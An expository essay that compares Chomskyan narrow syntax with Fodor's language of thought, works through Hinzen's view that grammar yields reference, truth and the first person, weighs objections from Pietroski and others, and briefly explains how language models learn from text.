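# Grammar, the language of thought, and what they imply for language models

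## What are narrow syntax and the language of thought?

Narrow syntax and the language of thought are two proposals about what explains the human ability to form complex thoughts and sentences. Narrow syntax, a concept from the linguist Noam Chomsky's later work, is the mental computation that combines words into nested structures, considered apart from how people pronounce or use those structures. The language of thought comes from philosophy, where Jerry Fodor argued that people think in an inner system of representation with its own syntax and meanings. The proposals may overlap, because if everyone already has a grammar that builds structured, meaningful expressions, it is not obvious why thinking should require a second system that does the same.

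Wolfram Hinzen, a philosopher and linguist, holds that grammar gives distinctively human thought its organisation, rather than expressing a kind of thought that existed before it. Other researchers treat thought and language as separate, some on philosophical grounds and others on evidence from neuroscience. The disagreement also matters for language models, the programs behind chatbots. These programs learn the form of language from text, and how much they have acquired by doing so depends partly on what grammar is.

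### Fodor's language of thought

Fodor set out the hypothesis in a 1975 book, reviving an idea that William of Ockham had worked out in detail around 1323. Philosophers often call the mental language Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives an example in which Mentalese has a word for whales and a word for mammals. The two combine into a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals, and the meaning of the sentence depends on the words and how they fit together. Someone who believes this and also believes that Moby Dick is a whale can conclude that Moby Dick is a mammal. Fodor held that this inference is a chain of events in the brain, each of which is an instance of a mental sentence and causes the next.

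Belief works the same way. To believe something is to stand in a particular relation to a mental sentence with that meaning, and hoping for it is a different relation to the same sentence. Whether Angie believes or merely hopes that David stole a candy bar, the sentence in her head is the same, but it plays a different role there.

*The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Mentalese as a formal language that all humans share but cannot observe by introspection. It is distinct from English and from the voice people hear in their heads while thinking. Fodor argued that a child must already have it to learn a first spoken language. The idea was appealing partly because it made reasoning look mechanically possible. A computer can get from "P and Q" to "P" using only the shapes of the symbols, and if its rules are good, true premises will lead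 to true conclusions. A brain that processed mental sentences this way could reason without anyone inside it reading them.

Fodor's two best-known arguments, which he developed with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in the 1980s, start from ordinary facts about what people can think. A person who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on until memory runs out. A finite brain cannot store infinitely many separate thoughts, but it could store a finite set of mental words and rules for combining them. If the rules can apply again to their own results, there is no limit to the number of thoughts they can produce. Philosophers call this unlimited capacity productivity. A critic can reject the premise that the capacity is unlimited, since nobody ever has more than a finite number of thoughts, and treat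 the infinity as a convenient idealisation that needs no explanation.

The argument from systematicity starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It does not assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts. If both thoughts are mental sentences, they contain the same three mental words, with the same meanings, in a different arrangement, so anyone equipped to think one is equipped to think the other. By contrast, being able to think that John loves Mary does not help anyone think that whales are mammals. If thoughts had no parts, it would be a coincidence that people who can think one of the thoughts about John and Mary can also think the other.

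One reason to posit mental sentences rather than pictures or maps is that people have beliefs with logical structure, such as "if she doesn't sing, then either he will conduct or the concert is off". A theory with only maps or images will struggle to account for these beliefs, because the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is "this map or that one". Some philosophers do propose mental maps, though, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images alongside Mentalese.

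These arguments support the claim that thoughts have parts which recombine. They do not show that the parts belong to a system other than the thinker's grammar, since sentences are productive and systematic too. In *Language as an instrument of thought*, Asoulin accepts Fodor's reasoning up to this point but proposes narrow syntax, instead of Mentalese, as the procedure behind specifically human thinking.

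### Building a sentence by Merge

Generative grammar, the tradition Chomsky founded in the 1950s, starts from the same puzzle about finite means. Speakers constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, even though their memory is limited. The minimalist version of the theory tries to explain this with as little machinery as possible. *Merge and the Strong Minimalist Thesis* (Chomsky, Seely and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on a single operation, Merge, which combines two items into one new unit.

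Their example is *I see the child*. The words move from the lexicon, the mental store of vocabulary, into a workspace, the collection of items available at that moment.

| Step | Merge combines | Workspace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing yet | [the, see, I, child] |
| 1 | *the* and *child* | [see, I, {the, child}] |
| 2 | *see* and {the, child} | [I, {see, {the, child}}] |
| 3 | *I* and {see, {the, child}} | [{I, {see, {the, child}}}] |

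A full derivation includes more than this, such as tense, but the principle is the same. From the second step on, Merge applies to something it has already built. This solves the puzzle, because a speaker with a finite lexicon and one operation can go on to build *Mary thinks that I see the child*, and then longer sentences.

The curly brackets mark sets, which have no order, so {the, child} and {child, the} are the same set. The structure shows that *the* and *child* combine with each other before the pair combines with *see*, but it doesn't specify which word comes first. The words get an order only when a speaker has to pronounce them one after another.

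Merge can also take a phrase from inside a structure and join it to the whole. Everaert, Huybregts and colleagues illustrate this in *Structures, Not Strings* with *John read which book*. Merging *which book* with that structure produces a new structure that contains the phrase twice. The speaker pronounces only the higher copy, as in *Guess which book John read*, but the hearer interprets the phrase in both places and understands the question as "for which book x is it true that John read x?"

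### Rules that follow structure

If grammar works on unordered sets, its rules should depend on structure, not word order. In *Towards a Biologically-Plausible Computational Model of Human Language Cognition*, Alers-Valentín and Fong illustrate this with the sentence *The man who fixed the car carefully packed his tools*, which can mean that he was careful in fixing the car or in packing his tools. If the adverb moves to the front, as in *Carefully, the man who fixed the car packed his tools*, it can only describe the packing, even though *fixed* is the nearer verb.

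That is odd if speakers go by distance along the string. *Fixed* is the fourth word after *carefully* and *packed* is the seventh, so the nearer verb loses. In the structure the distances come out the other way round:

[carefully [[the man who fixed the car] [packed his tools]]]

*Packed* belongs to the main predicate of the sentence, while *fixed* is deeper in the structure, in a clause inside the subject. Speakers pick the structurally closer verb without any sense of computing anything. Alers-Valentín and Fong cite experimental evidence that the principle is already available to children at 18 months.

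The use of *anybody* also depends on sentence structure. The word needs a negative such as *not*, but it isn't enough for the negative to come first. *The book I bought did not appeal to anybody* is good English and *The book I did not buy appealed to anybody* is not, although *not* precedes *anybody* in both. In the second sentence, *not* is inside the clause about buying, so it doesn't apply to the rest of the sentence. Japanese has a similar word whose negative comes after it, and Everaert and colleagues argue that the same structural condition covers both languages. They also attribute children's mastery of such rules to an innate endowment specific to language. That claim needs separate evidence, because the examples show what adult speakers know but not how they came to know it.

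Narrow syntax passes the structures it builds to other systems at points that linguists call interfaces. In Asoulin's summary of the theory, every expression carries two sets of instructions. One goes to the sensorimotor systems, which handle speech or sign, and covers features such as word order, stress and syllables. The other goes to what Chomsky calls the conceptual-intentional systems, roughly the systems of thought. These need the structure's hierarchy, for instance to determine how much of a sentence a negation applies to.

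### A similar name for something else

Narrow syntax is easy to confuse with the "faculty of language in the narrow sense" (FLN), of which it is a key component. Narrow syntax generates structures, while FLN also includes the mappings from those structures to the interfaces. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) introduced the term FLN in *The Faculty of Language* so that biologists and linguists could compare humans with other animals without misunderstanding each other. They defined FLN as the core computation alone, and the broad faculty of language as that computation together with the sensorimotor and conceptual-intentional systems. They hypothesised that FLN comes down to recursion, the capacity of an operation to apply to its own output, and that nothing else in the language faculty is unique to humans.

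In 2005 the same three authors used the term differently. Wacewicz (2012), in *The narrow faculty of language*, finds that they had swapped their definition and their hypothesis. In 2002 they defined FLN as the computational core, and its uniqueness to humans was a conjecture for biologists to test. In 2005 they defined it as whatever is unique both to humans and to language, and allowed that this might be nothing. They said they had meant this all along, which Wacewicz shows to be false.

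The difference affects how to weigh evidence about narrow syntax. If someone found a bird that applied operations recursively, FLN in the 2005 sense might be empty, but people would still build sentences by Merge.

### Four views of language and thought

Fodor holds that thought has its own language and that spoken language comes after it. Knowing English means knowing, for example, that people use the words *there are cats* to express the thought that there are cats. The sentence gets its meaning from the thought, and a creature that never spoke could still have the thought.

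Chomsky treats the inner language as an instrument of thought. By "inner language" he means the computational system in one person's head, rather than a shared language such as English. Speech and sign express what this system produces, and communication is one of its several uses. Everaert and colleagues draw this conclusion from evidence like that above, since linear order seems to matter for producing and perceiving language but not for meaning. Asoulin distinguishes a weak sense of "instrument of thought", that people use language mainly to express thoughts, from a strong sense, that language structures some thoughts they could not otherwise have, and defends the strong one. Chomsky's own position is harder to determine. Dupre (2020), in *What would it mean for natural language to be the language of thought?*, collects remarks in which Chomsky finds the case for an independent language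 of thought unconvincing, stops short of identifying language with thought, and elsewhere writes of a language of thought that the inner language itself provides. The architecture is the same throughout, with syntax on one side of an interface and systems of thought on the other.

Hinzen (2014), in *What Is Un-Cartesian Linguistics?*, removes that interface. On the view he calls Cartesian, thought is complete in itself and language only reflects it. His Un-Cartesian hypothesis is that grammar explains why humans can think in propositions, the sort of thing that is true or false. Words supply general concepts, and grammar brings reference, predication and truth. Hinzen does not object to saying that pets or insects think, or that humans sometimes think in images. In the abstract of his 2013 paper *Narrow syntax and the language of thought*, on PhilArchive, he likewise grants that humans may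 share some forms of thought with other animals, and looks to grammar to explain the rest. As Dupre notes, the language of thought Hinzen rejects is one that exists in addition to natural language.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language mainly serves to pass on what people already think. They say that languages show signs of design for efficient communication, and that no form of thinking tested so far requires language in adults, partly because some people with severe language loss still reason well. They add that language has transformed human culture by transmitting knowledge. Watumull, a minimalist, replies in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool* that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves.

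These four positions address partly different questions. Fedorenko and colleagues ask what language does and leave open what thoughts consist of, so Fodor could accept nearly everything they say. They do disagree with Hinzen, but how much depends on what counts as thought. They include knowledge of the world and all kinds of reasoning, whereas his hypothesis is about thought in propositional form. The two sides also mean different things by language. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that the brain's language network corresponds to FLN, but by their own account it responds to word meanings as well as sentence structure, so a finding about the network is not necessarily a finding about narrow syntax.

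### How language models learn

A language model begins with no grammar and no vocabulary of concepts. Its developers first cut text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. After *I see the*, a model with some training might give *child* a modest probability, *problem* a higher one, and *of* almost none.

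Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the text. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the developers try to make this quantity as small as possible:

Loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is the penalty for one prediction. It is near zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls. An algorithm works back through the network to find how each weight contributed to the penalty, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats the process over a huge amount of text. The model receives only strings, and nobody has to label the nouns, bracket the phrases or mark *packed* as structurally closer to *carefully* than *fixed* is. If the model ends up following structure, it does so because structure helps predict strings.

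In the 1980s, some researchers proposed neural networks as a replacement for mental sentences. Such a network has no store of written-out symbols and no central processor to move them about. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the arguments from productivity and systematicity against this proposal. A network that handled *John loves Mary* and *Mary loves John* equally well would not settle the dispute, because it might be implementing a system of symbols in its weights.

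For leading models, predicting text is now only part of the training. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models described joint training on text, images, audio and video. In 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a method in which the model produces attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may depend on whether a calculation is right or a program runs, rather than on whether the model predicted an author's next word. The strongest models of 2026 combine both kinds of training.

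"Text-only", strictly meaning trained only on written text, therefore describes at most a stage in training these systems, and otherwise an idealised case. The idealised case is still useful because it isolates what a model can learn from the form of language alone. But an argument that such a model cannot know what *child* refers to would need extra steps before it applied to a model also trained on photographs of children.

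## How, on Hinzen's account, does grammar produce reference and truth?

On Hinzen's account, the word *child* by itself supplies a lexical concept, roughly a general idea of what children are like, but does not refer to anyone. Speakers can refer to a particular child only when the word is part of a phrase such as *this child*, and they can say something true or false only when that phrase is part of a sentence. The un-Cartesian hypothesis, that grammar explains why people can think in propositions, depends on this account of reference and truth.

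### What word meanings lack

Hinzen begins with a model of memory that the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed in 1969. They represented general knowledge as a network, with a node for each concept and links to its properties. BIRD has links to HAS WINGS and CAN FLY, and CANARY sits below BIRD and shares its properties. When one node becomes active, activation spreads to its neighbours. Such a network can explain why *dog* brings barking to mind rather than feathers, and why a canary seems a more typical bird than an ostrich. It can even be used to confirm that a canary is a bird.

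For Hinzen, the network is a model of how much meaning people could have without grammar. It cannot separate what a thought is about from what the thinker thinks about it. If WING and BIRD are associated, the thought could be about a wing, for example that it is broken, or about a bird, for example that it has wings. The association between COLLIE and DOG is the same in *a collie is a dog*, which is true, and *a dog is a collie*, which is not. These sentences differ only in which phrase is the subject and which is the predicate.

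Truth also doesn't depend on how strong an association is. *This dog has feathers* would be surprising to hear, but it could be true of some dog. *Birds fly*, *birds often fly* and *most birds fly* draw on the same association, but each makes a different claim.

A defender of networks could point out that CAN FLY already looks like a predicate, and that Collins later worked with Elizabeth Loftus on a version whose links had labels such as IS and CANNOT. Hinzen answers that the labels are themselves grammar. This seems right about the diagrams, but a psychologist has to write the links down in some language, so the labels don't show that the links in the brain are grammatical too. Hinzen does have an argument from economy. People already have grammar to draw these distinctions, so there is no obvious need for another system.

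He applies the same reasoning to memory. Anyone can share the general knowledge that dogs bark, but remembering that a dog bit me yesterday involves a particular dog, a particular time and me. The concept DOG is the same in both cases, and the memory adds to it exactly what articles, tense and pronouns add to words. Hinzen concedes that this match could be a coincidence but sees no reason why it should be.

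### Concepts plus grammar

Many theories of meaning treat grammar as a way of building larger concepts out of smaller ones. Hinzen writes this down as an equation, labels it wrong, and puts another beside it:

Wrong: concepts + grammar = more concepts

Right: concept + grammar = reference

The compound *dog hater*, for example, combines two concepts into a more complicated one, which applies to anybody who hates dogs. But it comes no closer to picking out a particular person than *hater* does alone. A speaker can use *the dog hater* to pick someone out, although *the* doesn't seem to express a concept. Even within a compound, the arrangement of the words affects what a speaker can refer to. *Dog food* is a kind of food, while a *food dog* would be a kind of dog.

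Grammar has to explain only one of the three kinds of reference that Wolfsdorf (2017), in *Hinzen on Grammatical Reference*, distinguishes in Hinzen's work. This is grammatical reference, which a speaker achieves with *the dog I saw yesterday*. A word like *dog* has lexical reference to a general kind of thing. An alarm call has functional reference, because a predator causes it. Monkeys and chickens have alarm calls for particular predators, so the equation would be implausible if "reference" covered every relation between a signal and a thing.

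An animal that calls only when it perceives a predator has no difficulty connecting the call with the predator. People can think about dogs with no dog around, so they need some way to connect the concept with a particular dog when they want to talk about one. Children first do this by pointing. Around their first birthday, they point at a dog to pick it out and say "dog" to describe it. Over the next year and a half, they learn to pick out a particular dog with grammar, which also works when the dog is out of sight.

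According to Hinzen, a speaker needs four things to refer with *the dog I saw yesterday*: the determiner *the*, a description that fits one relevant dog, a structure that joins the two into a phrase and connects it with the rest of the sentence, and a time and place of speaking. Without a time and place, *I* and *yesterday* would pick out nothing. He calls this setting the deictic frame and pictures it as a triangle, with the speaker, the hearer and whatever they are talking about at the corners.

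Structure is on the list because a phrase's position in a sentence can affect whether it refers to something, even when the determiner and the description stay the same. Hinzen borrows an example from the philosopher William Lycan: *I wished her husband wasn't her husband*. As the subject, *her husband* picks out a certain man, while as the predicate it describes the role that the speaker wishes he didn't have. If it picked out the man both times, the wish would be that he was not himself. The words and their meanings are the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the phrase's position.

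Wolfsdorf worries that the account is circular. Hinzen explains this kind of reference by grammar, but he explains grammar by its functions, and the most basic of these is reference. Wolfsdorf finds a partial answer in pointing. If referring means situating a concept in time and place for a hearer, we can define reference without mentioning grammar, and the claim that people refer by means of grammar becomes substantive.

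This solution has a problem, because infants can point before they have much grammar, if any. In *From Infant Pointing to the Phase*, Hinzen and Martín even describe a pointing infant as communicating a proposition, for instance that there is an aeroplane over there. They treat such pointing as the first sign of the human capacity for grammar, and note that other animals don't do it. They may be right, but then "grammar" includes more than the arrangement of words, and it becomes harder to say what would count as reference without grammar.

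### From *dog* to *this dog*

Reference comes in degrees on this account, and the degrees follow the grammar. Hinzen illustrates this with five sentences about a meal:

| Sentence | What is new | What the speaker refers to |
|---|---|---|
| I ate dog | nothing yet | some dog meat |
| I ate dogs | plural ending | individual animals, but no particular ones |
| I ate a dog | indefinite article | one animal, which the speaker may or may not have in mind |
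| I ate the dog | definite article | one definite animal |
| I ate this dog | an element of pointing, as if "the" plus "here" | one animal, located relative to the speaker |

The concept DOG stays the same from top to bottom, but the changes affect what sort of thing the speaker refers to: a substance, some individuals or one particular individual. Hinzen calls this the formal ontology of reference. Each sort builds on the ones before it, since nobody can refer to a particular dog without treating dogs as individuals. The process stops after *this dog*. A speaker can say *this brown dog right here*, but the extra words are redundant if the hearer already knows which dog it is.

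We can test where a phrase falls on the scale without relying on how specific it feels, because the higher a phrase is, the worse it works as a predicate. *He is a dog* is a good description of somebody. *He is the dog* starts to sound like identifying which one he is, and *he is this dog* hardly works as a description at all. The scale also lets Hinzen avoid a debate that began with Bertrand Russell in 1905, about whether phrases like *the murderer* really refer, because he can place them in the middle.

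Wolfsdorf finds the idea of a scale not entirely clear or coherent. On his reading, a phrase is referentially stronger when it depends less on the descriptive content of its noun. This differs from picking something out more exactly. *The tallest dog in Norway* picks out one animal entirely by description. *It* contains almost no description, and in *every dog thinks it is hungry* it doesn't pick out any particular dog. Hinzen's five sentences don't separate the two measures, which works for *dog* and *this dog* but not for every phrase.

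English articles make the steps easy to see, but many languages have none. Chinese is one, and its speakers are obviously no worse at referring than speakers of English. Hinzen says that such languages support his view, because their speakers refer in all the same ways, so the mechanism must be grammar rather than a particular word like *the*. In *Entrevista* (França and Maia 2015), he also says that *man* inside a phrase with an empty determiner slot already differs in meaning from the bare concept MAN.

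Positing an empty slot is convenient, so there should be some evidence for it besides the meaning it is meant to explain. Word order sometimes provides evidence that grammar is involved. In Mandarin, *kèrén lái le* ("guest come") normally means that the guest has arrived, while *lái kèrén le* ("come guest") means that a guest has. Word order here marks the difference that English marks with "the" and "a". This supports the general claim about grammar better than it supports the claim that there is a silent determiner.

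### Edge and interior

Hinzen divides every referring phrase into two parts. The interior contains the description, such as *man*. The edge contains whatever fixes the kind of reference, such as *the*. With brackets, *the man* looks like this:

[the [man]]

Martín and Hinzen, in *The Grammar of the Essential Indexical*, match each kind of reference to a way of filling the two parts:

| Kind of reference | Edge | Interior |
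|---|---|---|
| Predicative | empty | *man* |
| Quantificational | *a* | *man* |
| Referential, third person | *John* | empty, because the name has moved to the edge |
| Deictic | *this*, or a pointing finger | *man*, which is optional |
| Personal | *I* | empty |

English illustrates the top row poorly because it requires an article even in *he is a doctor*. German uses no article in *er ist Arzt*.

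Proper names, such as *John* in the table, look like a counterexample. *Russell* refers to one definite person but has no determiner. Like *dog* in *I ate dog*, it should therefore be at the bottom of the scale. Hinzen adopts the linguist Giuseppe Longobardi's 1994 solution, in which a name starts in the noun position and moves to the determiner position, so the edge is not empty.

In Italian, the movement shows in the word order. *Il mio Gianni*, "the my Gianni", has an article, and the name follows the possessive. Speakers can also leave the article out, but then the name has to come first, as in *Gianni mio*. *Mio Gianni*, which has neither an article nor a name at the front, cannot be a subject. In English, the movement doesn't change the word order, but it does affect the meaning. When an article fills the determiner's position, the name can't move there and serves as a description,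 as in *the early Russell*, which describes a stage of Russell's career. In *No John is proud of his name*, *no* fills that position, and *John* means something like "person called John".

Longobardi's account also lets Hinzen explain what the philosopher Saul Kripke called rigidity. Even if people wrongly believe that John is the mayor and that he is handsome, *John* still refers to the same man. Hinzen's explanation is that the descriptions that identify a referent belong in the interior, and the name has moved out of it. That can't be all there is to rigidity, though, because many philosophers think that *this man* is also rigid, and its interior still contains the noun *man*.

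### Clauses and truth

Clauses have an edge and an interior too. In Chomsky's later theory, sentences are built in stages called phases. Hinzen and Martín hold that each kind of phase refers to a different kind of thing: noun phrases to objects, verb phrases to events and clauses to propositions.

Clauses also have their own scale. In *she seems to be a man*, the part after *seems* has no tense, and nobody would add *tomorrow* to it. In *she wants to become a man*, *tomorrow* is fine. In *we think she is a man*, the smaller clause has its own subject and tensed verb, but the speaker claims only that we think so. To claim that she is a man, the speaker has to use *she is a man* as a whole sentence. Hinzen says the process stops there, as it did at *this dog*. Speakers can add a tag, as in *John blew his nose, didn't he?*, but they can't add a tag to the tag.

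Hinzen compares the word *that* at the front of a clause to the article in front of a name. We don't use *the Russell* to refer to Russell, or *that Russell is a philosopher* to assert that he is one. He explains both in the same way. For a clause to be an assertion, its verb has to move to the edge of the clause, and it can't do so if *that* is already there. This movement is usually hidden in English but visible in German. The verb comes second in *Russell ist ein Philosoph* but stays at the end in *dass Russell ein Philosoph ist*, where *dass* ("that") introduces the clause.

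Hinzen also uses the comparison to explain why English speakers can drop *that* after *believe*, as in *I believe John left*, but not after *resent*. For Hinzen, the clause after *resent* refers to a fact, much as *the man* refers to a man, while the clause after *believe* presents a proposition that may or may not be true. This would also explain why speakers can say *Russell is a philosopher, I believe* but not *Russell is a philosopher, I resent*. In the first, the speaker makes a claim and then softens it. The second fails because *resent* needs an established fact, and the speaker is only now making the claim.

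In a whole sentence, how the speaker describes things also stops affecting whether the claim is true. If Superman is Clark Kent, then *Superman is in Paris* and *Clark Kent is in Paris* are true in the same circumstances. But *Lois believes that Superman is in Paris* may be true while *Lois believes that Clark Kent is in Paris* is false, because Lois doesn't know they are the same man. Hinzen concludes that only whole sentences carry truth values.

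Taken in an ordinary sense, this claim is too strong. If we think she is a man and she is one, what we think is true, even though *she is a man* is only part of the sentence *we think she is a man*. Someone who says *if she is a man, she is lying* asserts neither half, but reasoning with the sentence requires that the first half can be true or false. The claim is more plausible if it is about presenting something as true. But then grammar is not enough, since an actor who says *she is a man* on stage uses the same grammar and asserts nothing. At most, grammar gives people a form they can use to assert things.

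### Is truth a matter of grammar?

Philosophers have tried for a long time to say what truth is. Water turned out to be H₂O, but nothing similar has worked for truth. What nearly everyone accepts is a family of equivalences like this one:

"John left" is true if and only if John left.

Philosophers called deflationists think that equivalences like the one between *it is true that John left* and *John left* tell us all there is to know about truth. Hinzen agrees that there is no hidden substance to discover and offers a reason. The word *true* adds nothing that *John left* lacked when someone asserted it. *Likely* is different, because *it is likely that John left* and *John left* are not equivalent. On his view, truth comes from the structure of a sentence and not from the content of a word, which is why philosophers who examine the content of *true* find so little there. The structure does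 not determine whether John actually left.

The equivalences show that the word *true* is dispensable in such cases, but not that truth belongs to grammar. Fodor could write the same equivalence for a sentence of Mentalese, and it would be just as obvious.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski doubts that grammar produces truth at all. *Précis of Conjoining Meanings* (Pietroski, 2020) describes the meaning of an expression as an instruction for building a concept. The instruction for *green bottle* is to access one concept through *bottle* and another through *green*, and to conjoin them. This is close to the equation that Hinzen calls wrong. On Pietroski's view, people can use a full sentence to build a complete thought, which may be true or false, but the sentence itself has no truth value, even in a particular context.

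One of Pietroski's arguments involves two chipmunks running round a tree. Alvin is happily chasing Theodore, Theodore is unhappily chasing Alvin, and neither realises that the other is chasing him. *Alvin chased Theodore gleefully* seems right, and so does *Theodore chased Alvin gleelessly*. On a standard analysis, each sentence is true if there was an event of the right kind, gleeful in the first case and gleeless in the second. But there seems to be only one event, and it can't be both gleeful and gleeless. Pietroski takes this as evidence that the structure of a sentence reflects how speakers think about an episode, but doesn't determine what the world must be like for the sentence to be true.

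Hinzen knew of this view before Pietroski's book appeared and replied to it in a footnote. He argued that *snow is white* can be true or false and *the snow's colour* can't, so whether an expression can be true varies with its grammar. Some further system might be responsible for truth, but positing one would be uneconomical if language is sufficient. This reply does little to answer Pietroski, because he disputes that language is sufficient for truth. He can accept that full sentences differ from phrases in this way, since he says that people can use sentences to build complete thoughts.

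Hinzen could give a better reply about the chipmunks. He holds that events depend on how speakers choose to refer, and do not simply exist in the world beforehand. He could therefore say that the two sentences refer to two events in one episode, but he would still have to explain what makes each sentence true.

Pietroski's favourite sentence, *my favorite sentence is not true*, is more difficult for Hinzen. It seems to be true if and only if it isn't. Hinzen restricts his equivalences to sentences without the word *true*, so they don't produce the contradiction. But the sentence is still complete, anyone can assert it, and it has all the grammar that truth is supposed to require. Glanzberg (2020), in *But Without …?*, takes a position between the two. He follows Pietroski in emphasising how meanings relate to concepts but makes some room for truth conditions.

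### The problem of meaningless grammar

If the purpose of grammar is to turn concepts into reference and truth, its rules should contribute to meaning. Structural Case, which is visible in English pronouns as the difference between *he* and *him*, seems not to. In both *I expect that he will leave* and *I expect him to leave*, the same man is expected to leave, but the form of the pronoun changes. Linguists commonly hold that structural Case has no meaning and simply follows from a phrase's position.

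Hinzen admits that evidence for the common view would count against his programme, or at least limit it. He argues that structural Case marks relations that people need in order to refer to a specific event and claim that it happened. The two sentences about leaving fit this argument fairly well. *He* appears in the clause with its own tense, which could stand alone as an assertion, and *him* appears in the one that couldn't. But the qualification "or limit" makes the programme much harder to refute. Hinzen told França and Maia that the more meaningless principles grammar has, the weaker his hypothesis becomes. So a single meaningless rule would not refute it, and he doesn't say how many would.

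This is also why he has tried to stop using the word "syntax", although it appears in the title of his 2013 paper. He told França and Maia that people take "syntax" to mean a purely formal structure that has no meaning until some other component adds it, so the claim that meaning comes from syntax makes no sense to them. "Grammar" is an older word, and for most of its history it did not suggest anything meaningless. He compares grammar with the planets, whose motion astronomers can study formally although planets are not formal objects. He also objects that Merge, as linguists currently define it, is so general that it reveals nothing about what is special to language.

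### The first person

The scale of reference continues above *this dog*. People can say *I like this*, with no noun, but not *I like the*. The pronouns *he* and *she* come next, then *you*, and *I* is at the top. Each step involves less description. *He* suggests that the referent is male, while *I* doesn't describe the referent at all. Hinzen tests this by adding descriptions to the pronouns. He accepts *He who enters through this door will be shot* but rejects the same sentence with *you*. Not everyone will agree, since *you who enter here* is familiar from translations of Dante. His other example is clearer, because people can say *you linguists are crazy* but not *I linguist like my job*.

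In English, *I* also seems to be the most independent pronoun. In *John thinks he is smart*, *he* can depend on *John* for its reference, but in *John thinks I am smart*, *I* has to refer to the person speaking. Pronouns don't behave this way in every language. *An alternative theory of indexical shift* (Sundaresan 2019) gives an example from Uyghur, a Turkic language, that translates word for word as "Ahmet said that I left". It means that Ahmet said he himself had left, and can't mean that the person now speaking had left. The Uyghur pronoun still refers to a speaker, but that speaker is Ahmet, not the person uttering the sentence. Since Hinzen's claims are about grammar in general, he can't rest the special status of the first person on how *I* behaves in English.

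The shortness of *I* is another apparent problem, because reference is supposed to get stronger as grammatical structure gets more complex. Martín and Hinzen argue that the complexity is hidden in the edge, and they look for it in the short object pronouns of the Romance languages. In colloquial Catalan, "to them" is *els hi*, which visibly combines *els*, "them", with *hi*, a place word like "there". They conclude that the pronoun has an extra layer relating it to the people in the conversation, and that pronouns for "me" and "you" have the same layer even where their form doesn't show it.

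According to Martín and Hinzen, no name or description can replace *I*, because a form of reference with more grammatical structure can't be replaced by one with less. The philosopher John Perry imagined an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself. He could learn every fact in the book about Rudolf Lingens without realising that he is Lingens. He lacks a thought that he would express with *I*.

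Hinzen then turns to the self, which philosophers have variously taken to be an immaterial substance, a body, a bundle of perceptions or a kind of computer program. None of these theories gives language any role, yet philosophers constantly talk about the "first-person perspective", a term from grammar. They can't replace it with "referring to oneself", because someone angry at their reflection says *I hate you*, not *I hate me*, and uses both *I* and *you* to refer to themselves. Hinzen concludes that if using the first person is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of self-knowledge, then there are no selves without grammar.

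That condition is far from certain, but later work states the conclusion more firmly. Hinzen and Schroeder (2015), in *Is 'the First Person' a linguistic concept essentially?*, call grammar and the human form of selfhood "an inextricable unity", on the grounds that nobody has explained the first person in other terms. Hinzen, Martin and Wiltschko (2024), in *A new argument for linguistic determinants of human thought*, use Person and Tense to argue more broadly that human thought is not independent of language.

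The weak point is the claim that grammar is necessary. Lingens needs a thought that English speakers express with *I*, but it doesn't follow that the thought is made of grammar. Fodor could say that Mentalese has a symbol that each thinker uses only for himself or herself. Infants are a problem too. Tangeten's master's thesis, *The Phenomenology and Linguistics of Schizophrenia* (2018), draws on the developmental psychologist Daniel Stern to argue that babies already have a minimal self, a sense of being the one who is having their experiences. She thinks this sense lasts throughout life and does not become linguistic when the child learns to talk. Hinzen could accept a self of this kind, just as he accepts that animals think in their own way. His argument would then be about people's ability to think of themselves as *I*, and a creature without grammar could still have a self.

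## Does human thought need a language of its own besides grammar?

Fodor could give the same reply about almost anything in grammar as about the word *I*. He could say that symbols in Mentalese contribute to thoughts whatever articles, tenses and pronouns contribute to sentences, and that sentences only convey it. Since this is hard to refute, Hinzen argues instead that Mentalese is unnecessary. He made one argument for this in 2013 and another, with two colleagues, in 2024.

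### The argument from a match

Hinzen (2013), in *Narrow syntax and the Language of Thought*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Some human thought has an organisation that other animals' thought apparently lacks.
2. The organisation of grammar matches it precisely.
3. Nobody knows of anything besides grammar that could organise thought in this way.
4. So grammar is what organises it, and people need no separate language of thought.

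The argument is an inference to the best available explanation, so its premises could all be true and its conclusion false, because somebody might yet discover another organising principle. Dupre compares the proposed identity to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, which scientists made by investigation, not by analysing the word "lightning". He adds that positing one system instead of two is an advantage only if one system explains the facts equally well.

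A match between language and thought does not show that they are the same thing. If language developed to express thoughts that people already had, as Fedorenko and colleagues suppose, it ought to fit those thoughts closely. The match could also arise because language reshaped a mind that could already think without it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) defend a view of this kind in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, arguing that language supplies compact abstractions that make some thoughts much easier to have.

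Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, uses neuroscience to argue for another intermediate position. He argues that how the nervous system works rules out Fodor's version of Mentalese, which requires the brain to process symbols much as a digital computer does. He thinks the evidence supports a weaker version, in which some representations in the brain mirror part of the structure of natural language. That would explain a partial match between grammar and thought without making them identical.

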